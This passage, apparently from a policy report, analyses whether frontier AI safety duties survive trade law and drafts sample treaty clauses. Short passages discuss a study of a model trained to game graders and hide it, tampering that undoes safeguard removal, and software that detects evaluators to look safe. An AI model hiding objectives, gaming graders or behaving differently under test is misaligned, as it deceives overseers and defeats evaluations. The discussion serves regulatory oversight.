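A duty to publish a safety framework easily passes. The framework mostly describes how a company manages risk rather than the characteristics of a robot, so the TBT Agreement may not apply to most of it. Where the agreement does apply, for example to the summary of test results, requiring publication is one of the least restrictive measures available. GATS only requires Canada to apply the same duty to like suppliers.

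Incident reporting passes for similar reasons. It doesn't delay sales, and a 15-day deadline applies equally to developers in Ohio and Ontario. Canada should accept reports electronically and not require a local office, since that requirement would burden foreign developers more than domestic ones.

Canada could probably require access to weights for both the robot and the online service, provided that it applies the requirement to all like models and runs a secure facility. No WTO rule protects weights as such. For a robot, however, Canada may demand only the information it needs and must keep it confidential, so it would have to explain why querying the model is not enough. It has a good answer if the robot carries its weights on board, because a skilled owner might extract them and train away the safeguards, and testers can't measure that risk through ordinary queries. Customers can't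 do this to a model that never leaves Virginia, but the online service also faces a looser necessity test.

Routine source-code inspection is the hardest duty to justify for the robot. If testing the finished model reveals more about its dangers than reading the code does, a complainant could propose testing as a less restrictive alternative, and Canada would probably lose under the TBT Agreement. GATS has neither a source-code clause nor a general necessity test, so an even-handed inspection of the online model could well survive a challenge. Canada would still breach USMCA by demanding the American developer's code, even if the demand complied with WTO rules.

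## Using public-policy and security exceptions

A government whose safety law breaches a trade rule can still win a trade dispute if an exception covers the law. General exceptions protect aims such as public health, and the government must justify its measure step by step to use one. Security exceptions require less proof, but some apply only in unusual circumstances.

Of the five test measures, routine inspection of source code most needs an exception, because it breaches USMCA outright. Access to weights may need one if the developer has to supply a local server. Any measure with a threshold that only foreign developers meet may also need one.

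### The three steps of a general exception

Article XX of the GATT contains the general exceptions for goods, and Article XIV of the GATS those for services. Their wording is so similar that tribunals use rulings on one to interpret the other. The defending government has to pass three steps:

1. **A listed aim.** The measure must serve an aim that the article names. The most useful ones for AI safety are protecting human life or health, maintaining public order (for services only) and securing compliance with a law that itself respects the agreement.
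2. **Necessity.** The panel weighs how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it and how much it restricts trade. It then compares the measure with any less restrictive alternative that the complaining country has proposed.
3. **Even-handed application.** The government may not apply the measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where like conditions prevail, or that disguises a restriction on trade. Lawyers call this part the chapeau, because it stands at the head of the article.

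The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panels, interpreted "necessary" strictly, placing it "significantly closer to the pole of 'indispensable'" than to merely making a contribution. But the defending government doesn't have to rule out every possible alternative. Once it has presented its evidence, the complainant has to propose a less restrictive measure, as under the TBT Agreement. The government can answer that the proposal would protect people less well, cost too much or run into serious technical difficulties.

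### How the United States lost over horse racing

The Appellate Body gave this explanation in 2005, in the dispute over online gambling. Antigua had challenged three US federal laws that banned remote betting. After losing on market access, the United States argued that the laws protected public morals and public order.

The United States' defence of its gambling laws easily passed the first step, since the laws addressed money laundering, fraud and underage gambling. At the second step, which tests necessity, the panel ruled against the United States because it had refused to negotiate with Antigua. The Appellate Body reversed this ruling because talks with an unknown outcome cannot be compared with a law. Antigua had offered no other adequate alternative, so the Appellate Body found the laws necessary.

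At the third step, the United States argued that its laws treated everyone alike. Antigua pointed to the Interstate Horseracing Act, which appeared to let American companies take horse-race bets by telephone or online. The United States replied that this act did not override the criminal laws, but it did not persuade the panel, and the Appellate Body upheld the panel's finding. The defence failed for this reason alone. The United States had not argued, as a fallback, that any discrimination was justified.

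Canada could make the same mistake with an AI law. Even if its inspection law were even-handed, it could lose a trade dispute because an older research statute exempted models from Canadian universities. Its lawyers should look for such exemptions before the law takes effect and prepare a safety reason for any that remain. A revenue threshold that exempted every Canadian developer would probably fail too.

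Uneven enforcement is harder to prove. Antigua complained that American prosecutors had not charged some domestic betting companies, but its evidence covered only five companies. The Appellate Body wanted to know how many suppliers there were and why prosecutors had not acted. An American developer would likewise need evidence from more than a few inspections to show that Canada was singling out foreigners.

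### How digital trade agreements use these exceptions

Article 32.1 of USMCA, in the International Trade Administration's *Exceptions and General Provisions* (2023), applies the exceptions in the first three paragraphs of GATS Article XIV to the digital trade chapter. Canada can therefore use them to defend a local-server rule or a threshold, although the articles on those subjects have no public-policy exceptions of their own. The CPTPP does the same through the Trans-Pacific chapter it took over, which Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) reproduces in its *Exceptions and General Provisions*.

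Neither agreement lists AI safety as an aim, so Canada would have to describe its law as protecting life, health or public order. That is easy if the danger is a pathogen, but harder if a model has deceived its developer without hurting anyone. A footnote in GATS limits the public-order exception to a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society.

Article 5(4) of the EU–Singapore agreement removes that difficulty for restrictions on data flows, because its footnote names safe and trustworthy AI as a legitimate objective. The list in the Official Journal of the European Union text also extends to "other comparable objectives of public interest" and takes account of changing technology. A panel would still interpret the objective "in an objective manner", so Singapore couldn't use the exception to justify an ordinary trade barrier by calling it AI safety.

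Naming the aim helps only with the first step, since Article 5(4) also has its own tests of necessity and discrimination. If Singapore breached another article, it could invoke the general exceptions in its free trade agreement with the EU, which Article 29 incorporates into the digital trade agreement.

### Would inspectors find anything in the source code?

Suppose Canada routinely inspects AI developers' source code, and the United States challenges the inspections under USMCA. Canada replies that the inspections save lives by finding faulty filters before a model helps someone make a biological weapon. The aim is vital, but the restriction is severe, since developers must reveal some of their most valuable secrets or leave the market.

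The United States then proposes an alternative: 30 days of query access, documents from the developer, and source code only after an incident or a failed test. USMCA already permits all of this. Canada now has to show that the alternative would miss dangers that routine source code inspections would catch. If the alternative would reveal the same dangers, the inspections are unnecessary and Canada loses, even though it may choose a very high level of protection.

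Canada's best argument is that software can be written to behave differently during tests. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. An AI developer's code could similarly detect an evaluator's account and send its prompts to a safer model. The test results would be misleadingly good, but an inspector might discover the switch by reading the code.

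Researchers first found Volkswagen's excess emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads, not by reading code. Canada could similarly buy access to an AI model anonymously and compare the answers with those given to its own evaluator. A mismatch would justify a specific investigation, in which USMCA lets the regulator see the code. Routine code inspection would therefore probably fail the necessity test.

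Better evidence could change that result. Canada could run a trial with volunteer developers, giving one team the code and another only query access and documents. If the first team repeatedly found serious faults that the second missed, Canada would have a much stronger case. In the gambling dispute, the panel discounted the American concern about organised crime because the United States had offered no concrete evidence that remote betting was especially vulnerable to it.

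### What testers learn from the weights

The evidence for deeper access to the model itself is stronger. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the automated systems that grade models' answers, and to conceal this. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

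This gives Canada's position limited support. The experiment involved one model and four teams, and the hidden objective was unrelated to weapons. The successful teams also had the training data, so the United States could argue that Canada should ask for data instead of weights.

Another 2025 study, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, deals more closely with the danger that worries governments. Che, Casper and colleagues studied models from which researchers had tried to remove harmful knowledge. They compared five kinds of attack that used only prompts with six that changed the model's weights or internal activity. Sixteen steps of further training undid even the best removal methods.

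Their results also show why testing with prompts alone can make a model seem safer than it is. A dangerous answer proves that the model has a dangerous ability, but safe answers may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt. Tampering gave a more cautious estimate of how well new prompt attacks would work.

Both studies suggest that access beyond ordinary queries makes a real contribution to safety, but they don't show that the Canadian government needs its own copy of the weights. The United States could propose that developers keep the weights on their own servers and let evaluators retrain the model and examine its internal workings remotely. This would reveal much of the same information with less risk of theft. The EU's 2026 regulation already provides for such access.

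Canada could object that a developer controls its own servers and might watch the tests or substitute a different model. Whether remote testing is good enough would then depend on the technical safeguards. A law that demanded weights only where a developer refused or could not provide adequate remote access would probably survive a challenge. Demanding them from every developer would be more vulnerable, except for models whose weights the developer plans to publish anyway.

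### How often the exceptions succeed

Critics doubt that careful drafting helps much, because governments nearly always lose when they rely on these exceptions. In *WTO General Exceptions*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Rangel (2022) counted 48 attempts between 1995 and 2021, of which only two succeeded. Both were American measures concerning natural resources, one to protect sea turtles from shrimp fishing and the other to protect dolphins from tuna fishing.

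| Step | Cases that reached it | Cases that failed there |
|---|---|---|
| The tribunal agrees to consider the exception | 48 | 8 |
| The measure serves a listed aim | 40 | 9 |
| The measure is necessary, or closely enough related to the aim | 31 | 17 |
| The government applies it even-handedly | 14 | 12 |

Most of the eight cases at the top involved measures under newer agreements on food safety or technical barriers to trade (TBT). This is a concern for rules on robots, because a government that breaches the TBT Agreement may not be able to use the GATT's general exceptions.

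Rangel's alarming count exaggerates the problem because it leaves out a dispute over France's ban on asbestos, in which the Appellate Body agreed that the ban met the conditions of the health exception. The omission follows a clear rule, since France had not breached the GATT and so did not need the exception. But the case is highly relevant to a government that wants to know whether a strong health measure can pass the tests.

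Defending governments also lose about 91% of all WTO cases that reach a final ruling, according to the same report. At that rate, they would have won about four of the 48 cases instead of two. The low success rate may partly reflect which cases governments bring, since they have little reason to spend years challenging a law they expect to survive. A policy can also survive a failed defence. The United States lost its first case over shrimp and turtles, changed how it applied the measure, and then won.

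There is also a case for strict tests. *General exceptions under the GATS*, a legal commentary, argues that the necessity test and the chapeau stop governments from using exceptions to protect domestic companies. But it adds that countries will open their markets further only if the rules accommodate their regulatory concerns. An exception that almost nobody can use would discourage them from doing so.

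On these figures, a government defending an AI safety measure would probably do better to rely on the exception for life and health where possible. The GATT exception for securing compliance with other laws accounted for about a third of the defences that tribunals analysed, but two-thirds of those that failed on whether the measure served a listed aim. The government should also prepare for the chapeau, since 12 of the 14 governments that reached it lost there. A legislature can avoid many chapeau problems by not favouring domestic developers.

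### Security exceptions at the WTO

Article XXI of the GATT lets a government take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only if the action relates to nuclear materials or to arms and military supplies, or takes place during a war "or other emergency in international relations". GATS has a similar article.

The WTO first ruled on the security exception in 2019, according to the case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had challenged Russian restrictions on goods crossing Russia, and Russia argued that no panel could review a security claim. Extracts in *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), a post on a trade law blog, show that the panel disagreed. The panel decided for itself whether an emergency existed, and defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis,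 or general instability in or around a state.

The panel gave Russia more freedom on the remaining questions and ruled in its favor. A government may define its own essential security interests, as long as it acts in good faith and does not relabel a commercial interest. The further a situation is from war, the more precisely the government must explain what it is protecting. Its measure must also be a plausible way to protect that interest, which is much easier to show than necessity.

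A model that could help someone kill thousands of people threatens a country's security, but Canada would have trouble fitting a testing law into the exception's list of circumstances. Such a law applies all the time, including to developers in friendly countries, and the risk that a lone user will make a pathogen is not an emergency between states. Testing whether a model helps with nuclear weapons might count as action relating to nuclear materials, but that would not cover the rest of the law.

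The exception suits a sudden crisis better. If a hostile government used a model to attack Canada's power grid, Canada could block the model and point to heightened tension with that country.

Bot Populi, an online platform that publishes criticism of digital policy, considers the same security exception in the WTO's e-commerce negotiations too narrow for AI. It says the exception covers only nuclear materials, military supplies and wartime. This description omits other international emergencies, which the exception also covers, but the criticism still holds for permanent safety rules.

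Panels have not made emergencies easy to prove. In December 2022 they rejected the American security defence of steel and aluminium tariffs because they found no emergency in international relations. *Separating the Political from the Economic* points out that it is also unclear whether a panel would demand more evidence in a dispute far removed from armed conflict. It also finds obvious economic motives behind Russia's restrictions, so the plausibility test may already let some protectionism through.

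### The broader exception in USMCA and the CPTPP

USMCA's security exception, Article 32.2, allows any measure that a government "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, and does not limit this to listed circumstances. The CPTPP's wording is almost the same. Canada would not have to prove that there was an emergency, and could defend even routine source-code inspections by explaining that they help prevent the spread of biological weapons.

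| Exception | Which aims count | Who judges necessity | Is there a chapeau? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATS Article XIV, also used in USMCA and the CPTPP | Listed aims, such as life, health and public order | The panel | Yes |
| EU–Singapore Article 5(4), for data flows | Legitimate public policy objectives, including safe and trustworthy AI | The panel | Yes, in similar words |
| GATT Article XXI | Essential security, in listed circumstances | The government, if its claim is plausible and in good faith | No |
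| USMCA Article 32.2 and CPTPP Article 29.2 | Essential security, with no list of circumstances | The government, perhaps subject to good faith | No |

A panel might still ask whether Canada was acting in good faith, which international law requires of every party to a treaty. The United States could not easily ask for a stricter review, because it has long maintained that panels may not second-guess a government's security claims.

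The security exception is a powerful defence for measures against catastrophic risks, but every other party can use it too. Mexico could demand an American developer's code on security grounds and pass it to a local company. The United States could complain of bad faith, but that would be difficult to prove. It might instead retaliate with tariffs and defend those as a security measure too.

Two governments could also use the exception against each other. Canada might require an American developer to deliver its model's weights for testing, while the United States prohibited sending them abroad. Each could claim that security required its rule, and neither would have to give way. The developer could not obey both, so it would probably have to withdraw the model from Canada.

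The exception would also weaken a treaty that tried to export safety duties. A country that had promised to require testing could decide that its security depended on its own developers moving faster, and suspend the tests. Article 32.2 also lets a government withhold any information whose disclosure it determines would harm its essential security interests. A partner that had agreed to share incident reports could therefore withhold those on the most dangerous incidents.

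## Drafting a binding safety clause

Negotiators who want partners to adopt an AI safety duty can borrow wording from existing trade agreements. Governments have already promised one another to pass certain laws, enforce them, follow outside standards, accept each other's tests and share warnings, and drafters could adapt all of these promises to frontier models. In 2023 a group of researchers proposed a more drastic clause, which would close markets to AI from countries that fail to regulate it.

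### Requiring a law

The most direct kind of clause commits each side to having a law. Three articles of the EU–Singapore agreement, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, do this with the words "adopt or maintain", each in more detail than the last. Article 6 requires a legal framework for personal data but leaves most of its contents to each side. Article 12 lists what consumer law must aim for, such as fair dealing and a way to get redress. Article 13, on spam, requires senders to identify themselves, obtain consent and let people opt out, and requires each side to give people redress against senders who don't comply.

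Article 13 is the best model for AI. If a clause only required a partner to have "a legal framework for AI safety", the partner could comply with a law that required developers to submit one page a year. But a more specific clause is harder to agree on. The EU and Singapore had privacy and anti-spam laws long before they signed, so they were mostly promising to keep them. A partner with no law on frontier models would have to pass one, and its parliament might refuse.

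A binding AI safety clause would be easier for governments to comply with if it borrowed wording from BSA, a trade association for software companies. A footnote in BSA's *Model Digital Trade Provisions on Cross-Border Data and Digital Trust* lets a government meet its duty to protect privacy through laws that enforce companies' "voluntary undertakings". With a similar footnote on AI, the United States could argue that its consumer law was enough, because regulators can already punish companies for breaking public promises. But this would place no duty on a developer that had promised nothing. California's SB 53 avoids this problem by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

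### Requiring a government to enforce its law

Labour and environment chapters aim to stop governments from ignoring good laws to attract business. Under the 2004 agreement between the United States, five Central American countries and the Dominican Republic, a government may not fail to enforce its labour laws "through a sustained or recurring course of action or inaction" that affects trade. But it only has to "strive" not to weaken those laws.

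A similar clause on AI could stop a government from excusing a developer from safety testing in return for a new data centre. The parties wouldn't have to agree on what an AI law should contain, so countries with very different rules could sign. But a partner with no AI law would have nothing to enforce, so this clause works best alongside a duty to have a law.

The labour wording also makes a breach hard to prove. The United States lost a case against Guatemala in 2017. The panel accepted that Guatemala had failed to enforce its labour law at several workplaces, but it did not accept that these failures formed a course of inaction affecting trade. USMCA's drafters responded by requiring panels to presume an effect on trade unless the accused government shows otherwise.

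An AI clause should copy that presumption and drop "sustained or recurring". Developers may release only a few frontier models a year in a given country, and a government that waived a single test could let a dangerous one through.

### Referring to an outside standard

A treaty can also refer to a standard that somebody else writes and updates. Article 20 of the EU–Singapore agreement, on electronic transactions, names a United Nations model law of 1996. Both sides know exactly what they accepted, but the reference stays fixed to the 1996 text. Under Article 17, the parties base their electronic invoicing rules, "as appropriate", on international standards, which the article doesn't identify by title or date. That reference keeps up with new standards, though the parties may disagree about which ones count.

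For AI, the harder problem is finding a standard worth naming in the clause. Drafters of environment chapters can refer to treaties that more than 190 countries have signed, but Khorana and Mahate point out that AI has no comparable global instrument. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on managing AI systems, is an obvious candidate, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a certificate under it doesn't show that any particular system is safe.

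Relying on a standard that doesn't exist yet is risky too. Under the AI Act, developers of high-risk systems can show compliance by following harmonised European standards. The standards bodies missed their original 2025 target and were still writing these standards in January 2026, according to *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). A treaty that relies on a future testing standard should therefore state which tests apply until that standard is published.

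Shipping law offers a way to keep a reference current. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, in a discussion of adaptive regulation, though it warns that AI governance can't simply copy existing institutions. Most technical amendments to SOLAS take effect on a set date unless enough governments object, so they don't have to wait for every parliament to vote. In an agreement between two parties, a single objection would block a change, so this method would speed up only the changes that neither party opposes.

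### Accepting a partner's test results

The EU and Singapore have promised only to try to recognise each other's tests. The EU and the United States went further in 1998, in an agreement covering products such as telecoms equipment. Each side kept its own product rules but accepted results from laboratories the other side had designated. A European laboratory could test a device against American requirements, so the manufacturer didn't need a second test in the United States.

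This arrangement suits AI because the partners don't have to agree on what makes a model dangerous. A Singaporean evaluator could run Canada's test, using Canada's criteria, and send the report to Ottawa.

The 1998 agreement worked for telecoms equipment, but its parts on electrical safety and medical devices never delivered the planned recognition. The two sides began relying on each other's inspections of medicine factories only in 2017. Regulators were slow to trust foreign inspectors even in fields with decades of experience, and AI evaluation is much newer. In 2024 Jones and colleagues wrote that nobody could yet determine what an effective audit of a complex AI system would look like, and warned against fixing one approach in trade rules.

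Existing networks could supply some of that trust. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) suggests building on IAF and ILAC, international networks of the bodies that check whether laboratories and certifiers are competent, but notes that both networks would have to extend their work to AI. A cautious clause could delay recognition until evaluators from both countries had tested the same models and reached similar results.

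### Sharing incident reports

Cybersecurity articles are the nearest model for a duty to warn a partner, but most of them are weak. The Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO), an intergovernmental body whose members include Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Pakistan, compares several in the commentary to its 2026 template for negotiators, the *Model Digital Economy Agreement*. On incident response, the parties to DEPA and the CPTPP merely recognise the importance of cooperation, while those to USMCA promise to endeavour to cooperate. A government could keep quiet about an attack without breaching any of these articles.

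Drafters can take the subject matter from these articles and a stronger verb from elsewhere. Article 6 of the EU–Singapore agreement provides that each party "shall inform the other Party" about certain measures on personal data. A government that adopted such a measure without informing the other party would clearly be in breach, and the same verb would work for AI incidents.

Defining an incident is harder. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a proposed American framework for frontier AI, cites a 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed it, there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report. A treaty that refers only to "critical" or "serious" incidents could create the same problem between two governments, so it should list at least some of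 the events it covers.

### Closing the market to uncertified countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed making market access depend on an AI system's country of origin. An International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country would have to write minimum standards into its law and show that it could enforce them. One version would require the country to license frontier models, the companies that train them and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell chips to those countries.

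Aviation works partly this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks whether other countries' regulators meet them. If a country falls short, the FAA can bar its airlines from flying to the United States. Trager and colleagues note that air accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. But aircraft and navigation also improved greatly, so these figures are weak evidence of certification's effect.

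The proposal has two strengths. First, each country would inspect its own developers, so OpenAI would show its secrets to American officials rather than to test facilities in ten countries. Second, it addresses the temptation to leave enforcement to others. A country could be required to adopt the import ban to keep its certificate, so it would have to take a deliberate step to avoid enforcing the rules. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a few large markets could cause a collapse.

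Some questions that the proposal left open in 2023 now have partial answers. The proposal anticipated that countries would combine licensing with liability. The American states that have legislated since then have mainly required disclosure, while the EU requires evaluations. An international body would therefore have laws to assess but no common minimum.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) shows one way countries might be graded. It sorts them by their rules for AI agents into tiers from S to D, and the top tier requires rules on permissions, oversight and traceability as well as some regulatory action. A checklist like this can't show whether the rules work. The Financial Action Task Force, the anti-money-laundering body that partly inspired the proposal, also assesses countries on 11 outcomes.

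Getting countries to join looks harder than it did. Trager and colleagues expect countries to join because they would otherwise lose access to members' markets, so a lot depends on who joins first. Neither the United States nor China signed the September 2026 call for mandatory testing. If the countries that did sign closed their markets to uncertified AI, they would mainly cut themselves off from the best models.

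Trager and colleagues argue that the import ban would probably be lawful at the WTO if it reduced the risks effectively. The first shrimp and turtle ruling, in 1998, makes that seem optimistic. The United States had certified countries whose fishing fleets used devices that let turtles escape from nets. The Appellate Body objected that the United States had turned away shrimp caught with those devices because they came from uncertified countries. A careful developer in an uncertified country could make the same complaint about its model. The United States later won after agreeing to accept different programmes that were comparably effective.

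A certification scheme could follow that example by accepting different laws that achieve similar results and letting individual developers qualify on their own. Letting developers qualify would reduce the pressure on their governments, though. Scientific disagreement about AI risk would be less of an obstacle. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that the WTO's asbestos ruling allows a government to rely in good faith on a minority view from qualified and respected scientists.

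The import ban is so broad that it would be hard to enforce. It could cover a car because one of its engineers had used an uncertified chatbot, and no customs officer could detect that. A condition on the model would be easier to apply. A European Parliament report on copyright takes this approach, calling on the EU to bar models that don't respect its copyright rules, wherever developers trained them. The report has no legal force, and its compatibility with WTO rules is an open question, according to *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026).

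Independent certification is another alternative to judging whole countries. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) describes a system in which the law sets the minimum, standards turn it into technical requirements, and certifiers check compliance with those standards. A digital trade agreement could support this without closing any market. It could also borrow peer review of regulators from the 2023 proposal, with each party letting the other's experts assess how well its AI authority works.

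### Two model texts

Negotiators short of time often start from a template. Two such templates are BSA's provisions, written in 2023 for talks on the American-led Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, and the DCO's model, which is a complete agreement. Both have an article on AI, but neither article requires any of the five test measures.

| Subject | BSA | Digital Cooperation Organization |
|---|---|---|
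| Rules for AI | Governments recognise the importance of frameworks for its "development and use" | Governments "should promote" frameworks for its use |
| Firmest duty on AI risks | Encourage organisations to manage high-risk uses | Promote transparency, where appropriate, when governments use automated decisions in trade administration |
| Source code | Almost the same as USMCA | Similar to USMCA, with more conditions on regulators |
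| Disputes | No article | Consultations, then arbitration if both sides agree |

BSA's wording has one advantage over DEPA's, because it mentions developing AI as well as using it. But the template's rules on what regulators may do are much firmer. Article 8 would commit governments to follow relevant international standards for digital services, including some that are not quite finished, or explain why not. WTO law has no such general duty for services. A government that accepted the whole template would take on a new constraint on how it tests hosted models, while its partner would promise only to encourage good practice.

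The DCO's article on AI is weaker than DEPA's because it uses "should promote" instead of "shall endeavour to promote". The commentary still describes it as a "shall endeavour" obligation, so a negotiator who read only the commentary would think the article was stronger than it is. The DCO's source-code article would also slow down a safety investigation. Before demanding code, a regulator must give written notice, consider less intrusive methods and issue a reasoned decision, which the company can appeal.

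The DCO's cybersecurity article is a better starting point for AI safety. Under it, the parties "shall adopt or maintain measures" to ensure cybersecurity, with due regard to international standards. A drafter could get close to a binding clause by replacing cybersecurity with AI safety and specifying the measures.

### Three sample clauses

The clauses below are illustrations, not text from any treaty. They are written for an agreement between two countries, with a joint committee and two annexes that the committee can amend. Annex A defines the covered models and lists the severe risks. Annex B sets out what makes an evaluator competent.

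A clause on pre-release testing could read: "(1) Each Party shall adopt or maintain a law that bars developers from releasing a covered model in its territory until they have given a competent evaluator at least 30 days of query access to test for severe risks. (2) Each Party shall accept a report on those tests from any evaluator, in any country, that meets the criteria in Annex B. (3) The committee shall review both annexes every 12 months. A change that its technical experts recommend takes effect after 90 days unless a Party objects."

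The threshold is in an annex so that the parties can change it without a new treaty. Annex A might initially cover models trained with at least 10^25 operations, plus any model with equally dangerous abilities that was trained with less compute. It has no revenue test, because such a test would be hard to defend against a claim of discrimination.

The thirty-day period matches the sample measure and guarantees evaluators a minimum amount of time. Governments can still decide whether a bad result blocks the release, since partners may agree on testing long before they agree on a pass mark. Query access avoids conflict with the source-code clauses, and accepting any competent evaluator keeps the clause from favouring one country's laboratories. A domestic confidentiality rule would also need to cover what evaluators learn about an unreleased model.

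The annexes need a yearly review because more efficient training can quickly make a compute threshold outdated. The EU and Singapore gave themselves three years to assess their article on data flows, which would be too long for these annexes.

> *Illustration: published safety framework*
>
> 1. Each Party shall adopt or maintain a law that requires the developer of a covered model to publish, before release, its procedures for managing severe risks and a summary of its test results, and to follow those procedures.
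> 2. The law may let the developer withhold trade secrets and details that would endanger security, if the developer states what kind of information it has withheld and shows that information to the authority on request.
> 3. The law shall require the developer to review its published procedures at least every 12 months.

The most important words are "and to follow those procedures", because without them a developer could publish an impressive document and ignore it. The clause doesn't prescribe the procedures, so countries with different ideas about AI safety could accept it. The deadline is the release date because customers and regulators need the information by then. Letting the authority see the withheld parts discourages a developer from labelling embarrassing results as trade secrets.

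> *Illustrative clause on incident reporting*
>
> 1. Each Party shall adopt or maintain a law that requires developers to report a serious incident involving a covered model to that Party's authority within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if life is in danger.
> 2. Serious incidents include deaths, serious injuries, theft of model weights and a model's unauthorised entry into a computer system, whatever the financial loss.
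> 3. Notwithstanding the general article on confidential information, the authority shall forward the report to the other Party's authority if the incident could affect people or networks there. It shall do so immediately if life is in danger, and otherwise within 72 hours. It may remove trade secrets that the other authority does not need to protect the public.
> 4. The receiving authority shall keep the report confidential but may share it, on the same terms, with other public bodies responsible for safety or security.
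> 5. The committee shall review the list of incidents and the deadlines every 12 months.

The list in paragraph 2 would cover a hack like the one on Hugging Face, which fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, provided the model itself was covered. The 15-day and 24-hour deadlines come from California law, so some developers already follow them. Forwarding needs its own deadline because an official could otherwise take months to pass on a report.

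The opening words of paragraph 3 deal with provisions like Article 37 of the EU–Singapore agreement, which lets a government withhold information if disclosing it would harm a company's commercial interests. Those opening words don't override a security exception, so a government could still withhold the most sensitive reports.

### Checking a draft for weak points

A drafter can check whether the verb is binding by trying to describe a breach. A government would breach the first sample clause if it had no testing law when the agreement took effect. It is hard to think of anything a government could do, or fail to do, that would breach the DCO's article on AI, which says only that it "should promote" good frameworks. BSA's "shall encourage" is barely stronger. If a partner needs time to pass a law, the clause should set a deadline and keep "shall".

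A numerical threshold in the main text is a warning sign, so it is worth checking the article on amendments to see who has to approve a change. Trager and colleagues gave 10^24 operations as an example threshold and noted that it would need adjusting. The EU has since chosen a threshold ten times higher, and California one a hundred times higher. A review date alone doesn't keep the threshold current, because the old one usually stays if the review ends without agreement.

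Confidentiality rules are easiest to check against a specific incident. Suppose a model breaks into a hospital's network. The AI authority gets the report, but the cybersecurity agency and the health ministry need it too. If the draft bars the receiving authority from disclosing reports to "any other body", neither will see it. Article 37 of the EU–Singapore agreement requires each side to keep confidential what the other submits to the treaty's committees, but doesn't specify which of the receiving side's agencies may read it.

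An exclusion from dispute settlement may be many pages away from the article it weakens. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership has firm-sounding rules on data, but its e-commerce chapter ends by barring governments from using the treaty's dispute procedure for anything in that chapter. The DCO's model has no explicit exclusion, but Article 19 requires the two sides to agree in writing on the forum, the rules and how to appoint the arbitrators. A government accused of a breach can therefore prevent arbitration by refusing to agree.

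## Winning partners' consent and enforcing the clause

A government that wants to spread AI safety duties needs partners willing to sign a clause and a way to enforce it. Both depend heavily on bargaining power. Most frontier developers are based in the United States or China, and neither country has shown any interest in signing.

### Which developers a clause can reach

If Canada and the EU adopted the three sample clauses on testing, safety frameworks and incident reports, the resulting laws would cover a few developers at home, such as Cohere in Toronto and Mistral in Paris. OpenAI or Alibaba would have to comply only if it offered a covered model in Canada or the EU. Either company could still train a model, use it internally for a year and sell it in Texas without being subject to those laws.

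This gap matters because a model can do damage during that year of internal use. Developers that give away their weights are also hard to regulate, because people in Canada can download the files from a server anywhere, and a company that charges nobody loses little if Canada closes its market. Canada could still regulate businesses that build paid products on those weights.

In other respects, the clause would have effects beyond its legal scope. People in Texas can read a safety framework that a developer publishes for European regulators. If a test finds a dangerous ability in the Canadian version of a model, the American version usually has it too, because developers rarely want to maintain a separate model for each country.

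### What market access is worth

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. Pressure from this one medium-sized market was enough to make OpenAI add clearer privacy notices and a way for users to keep their conversations out of training, and the service returned four weeks later. But in July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment.

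The Italian changes were cheap, which probably explains much of the difference. A developer will usually accept a duty if it costs less than leaving the market would. Suppose a developer makes a profit of $300 million a year in Canada. If Canada requires a pre-release test that costs $5 million, the developer stays. Now suppose Canada demands the weights, and the developer sees a 1% chance per year of someone stealing them from the test facility, which would cost it $50 billion. The expected loss is $500 million a year, more than its profit there, so the developer leaves.

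Several countries acting together have more leverage if they share one test. With five markets like Canada's, the developer would risk $1.5 billion in profit by refusing a $5 million test. A single shared facility for weights would also be worth accepting, since the expected loss of $500 million is less than that profit. Five separate facilities would raise the expected loss to about $2.5 billion, which is more than the five markets are worth to the developer.

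The threat to close a market is less credible than this arithmetic suggests, because hospitals, banks and software companies in the country making it would lose a tool that their foreign competitors still had. A government could reduce that harm by keeping older, already tested models available while it blocks a new one.

The EU, with about 450 million people, has the largest market of any likely sponsor, but even it has had to make concessions to Washington. In June 2026 its member states gave final approval to a deal under which most EU exports face a 15% American tariff while American industrial goods enter the EU duty-free, according to The Straits Times' *EU-US trade deal to take effect before Trump deadline* (2026). A smaller country that wants to regulate American developers should expect pressure too.

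### What Washington asks of its partners

The second Trump administration has negotiated Agreements on Reciprocal Trade, in which partners accept American demands on tariffs and regulation in the hope of lower American tariffs. *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), from the trade association CCIA, lists ten, with Malaysia, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Argentina, Bangladesh, Taiwan, Indonesia and Jordan. CCIA hopes they will become a template for later deals. All ten contain the loosely worded ban on discriminating against American digital products.

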